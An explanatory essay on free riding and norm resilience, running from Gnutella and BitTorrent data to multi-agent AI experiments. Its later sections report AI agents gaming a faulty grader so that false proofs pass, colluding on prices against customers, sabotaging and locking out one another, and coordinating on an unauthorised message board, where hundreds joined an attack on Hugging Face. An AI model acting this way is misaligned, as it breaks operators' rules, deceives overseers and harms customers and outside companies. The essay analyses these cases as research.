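Gnutella, a file-sharing network released in 2000, let users search for files on one another's computers. Sharing files used part of a person's internet connection and could lead to a lawsuit, but people could download files without sharing any. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled messages on the network for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared nothing. They warned that the system might collapse.

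Five years later, Gnutella was still growing. *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network* (Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie, 2005) reports that the number of people connected at any moment had tripled in a year to about 2 million.

Free riding does less damage in a file-sharing network than in a fishery, because copying a file does not use it up. Downloads still compete for sharers' bandwidth, and the service slows when too few people share. But a generous minority can keep it running, so a working service is poor evidence that most users follow a norm of sharing.

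The top 1% of sharing computers sent nearly half of all responses to searches. Losing them would have removed about half the responses, while users would hardly have noticed if a random 1% had disconnected. Counting how many members leave can therefore greatly underestimate a disruption.

Zhao and colleagues compare their own measurement with earlier ones.

| Network | Year | Users who shared nothing |
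|---|---|---|
| Gnutella | 2000 | 66% |
| Gnutella | 2002 | 25% |
| eDonkey | 2003 | 68% |
| Gnutella | 2005 | 15% |

On these figures, sharing on Gnutella became much more common as the network grew. However, Zhao and colleagues could contact only 19% of the computers they detected in 2005, because the others were behind firewalls or had already left. The true proportion of free riders could have been anywhere from about 3%, if all the other computers were sharing, to about 85%, if none were.

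*Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine, 2005), published in the same year, updated the figures from 2000 and reached the more pessimistic conclusion that the network's overall performance was getting worse. Growth in the number of users does not settle the disagreement, since people may keep joining a deteriorating service if they have no better one.

More than half of the computers connected to Gnutella at a given moment were gone five hours later. Yet among ordinary users the researchers could contact, 14% of those who soon left shared no files, compared with 16% of those who stayed longer. Sharing therefore does not seem to have depended on users staying long enough to learn a norm or return favours.

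Zhao and colleagues suggest that people shared more because they had faster connections and because software companies encouraged them to. Default settings can have a similar effect. Napster, another early file-sharing service, automatically saved downloads in a folder that other users could search, so people who never changed the settings kept sharing without deciding to. Turnover does little harm to this kind of cooperation because each newcomer's software shares files by default.

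BitTorrent relied on incentives to encourage people to share files. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, explains that people downloading the same file also upload pieces of it to one another under a tit-for-tat rule. They make many small exchanges rather than depend on one stranger for the whole file, and someone who stops uploading can expect slower downloads.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1, the tipping threshold falls to about 1% when each exchange has a 99% chance of leading to another. The file-sharing program can also punish free riders without slowing down anyone else. But once a person has downloaded every piece, they gain nothing by continuing to upload.

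The rule could also be exploited. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* reports that all users contributed some resources that did not directly improve their own downloads. This finding led to the design of BitTyrant, an alternative program that behaved more strategically. Part of BitTorrent's success therefore came from generosity that its incentives did not require, and users could withdraw it by installing different software. A popular update could change the behavior of thousands of users overnight, even if none of them decided to break a norm.

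### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

The group of 100 Google DeepMind agents mentioned earlier, in which cheating arose without a planted cheater, changed its behaviour much faster than any of these communities. Six DeepMind researchers asked the agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). The agents could write to one another, and a shared library displayed every submission that passed an automatic grader. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the grader, but only the grader itself enforced this rule.

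In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw that let false proofs pass. The exploit spread through the library in 27 minutes, and by then no open problems remained. About 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited other agents' work, boycotted the exploit or filed complaints.

The researchers set out to study collaboration, so nobody planted the cheat or chose when it would appear. The case is also closer to a social dilemma than the experiments with planted cheats, because each false proof seems to have used up a problem that another agent might have solved honestly. In those experiments, one agent's cheating did not make the others worse off.

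The group ran out of problems, which would have stopped the cheating even without the objectors, so the objectors may not be why cheating was limited to 14%. A new set of problems would have shown whether the objectors could restore honest work or whether more agents would have started cheating. The grader's flaw would have had to stay in place for this test, because fixing it would have stopped this cheat regardless of what the agents thought of it.

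The last 34 problems took about half as long as the first 37, so anyone watching only the number of accepted proofs would have seen the group speed up and no sign of trouble. A supervisor who inspected the library once an hour could have missed the entire spread, so in a group this fast, how often inspections happen matters as much as how strict they are.

### Staged conflicts between Claude agents

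Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. This example comes from a social dilemma, whereas the earlier evidence that copies of a model fail together came from exams and forecasts.

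In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each agent could gain by sending requests more often than the others, and without another way to coordinate, they soon sent them 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The agents overused the system without any outside shock, before a norm of restraint had formed.

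Agents in a market cooperated at their customers' expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even when they couldn't, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Keeping prices high is a social dilemma for the sellers, since any of them could win customers by charging less. Customers would want this norm to collapse, but banning private messages was not enough to end it.

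A lack of conflict can also be misleading, because agents can avoid conflict without cooperating. Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together over 12 hours. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents often made clashing changes and abandoned them, especially in larger groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashes mainly by leaving one another's files alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

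One experiment came close to measuring a recovery time. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the conflict never ended. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout, so an observer who stopped watching at that point would have mistaken it for a lasting breakdown.

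These times measure how long agents took to make peace for the first time, not to return to an existing norm. The conflict was also harder to settle than an ordinary social dilemma, because the program could end up in only one language. Still, if agents needed two hours to settle each dispute and a new one began every hour, they would rarely be at peace. Repeating the conflict with the same agents would show whether they settle later disputes faster.

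In a test of trust, Anthropic varied how often one source lied. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The agents did not know that any source might be unreliable, so they had to notice the contradictions themselves.

Groups found it harder to act on evidence that only one member had. In a further test, four agents discussed a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right. An agent that discovers a cheat may face the same difficulty, because it has to convince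 others who have seen only successful results.

### Unplanned contact between agents

The experimenters in these studies knew which agents could communicate. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI agents with separate assignments began coordinating on an unauthorised message board. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent, in an investigation cited by Wu and colleagues. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

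These agents cooperated with one another on a large scale while breaking their operator's rules. As in the market experiment, a group's success at cooperating is a poor guide to whether outsiders should want the cooperation to last.

The figures also cannot show how readily agents join in. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but that percentage leaves out agents that never found the board or saw it and stayed away. If 10,000 agents had seen it, only 7% of them would have been attackers.

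Wu and colleagues consider whether the agents found the same board through a hidden channel, through similar information given with their tasks, or independently. Blocking messages between agents would slow the spread if they told one another about the board, but if similar tasks led them there, new agents would keep arriving no matter how carefully the operator separated them.

Wu and colleagues describe another episode, in which agents calling themselves OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board. Neither episode began as a study of norms, so neither included a planned comparison with agents that had no place to meet.

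Other groups of agents meet by design. Passaro and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network where hundreds of thousands of agents form communities, and Emergence World, a continuously running environment where groups of dozens of agents have cooperated to create and maintain shared institutions. These are the closest AI equivalents of Reddit and Usenet, but a population's size and an institution's survival don't measure how resilient a norm is. To measure resilience, researchers need dated records of who joined and left, how often members broke a particular rule, and how long each disruption lasted.

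On Moltbook, such records would also have to link each agent to its operator and show how central the agent was in the network, because Passaro and colleagues describe interactions there as highly hierarchical.

In Emergence World, an institution might last because agents keep choosing to support it or because nobody has tried to undermine it. Researchers could test which is true by replacing some of the agents that maintain it with newcomers and timing how long the others take to restore it. They could then repeat this at shorter and shorter intervals until the institution no longer recovered.
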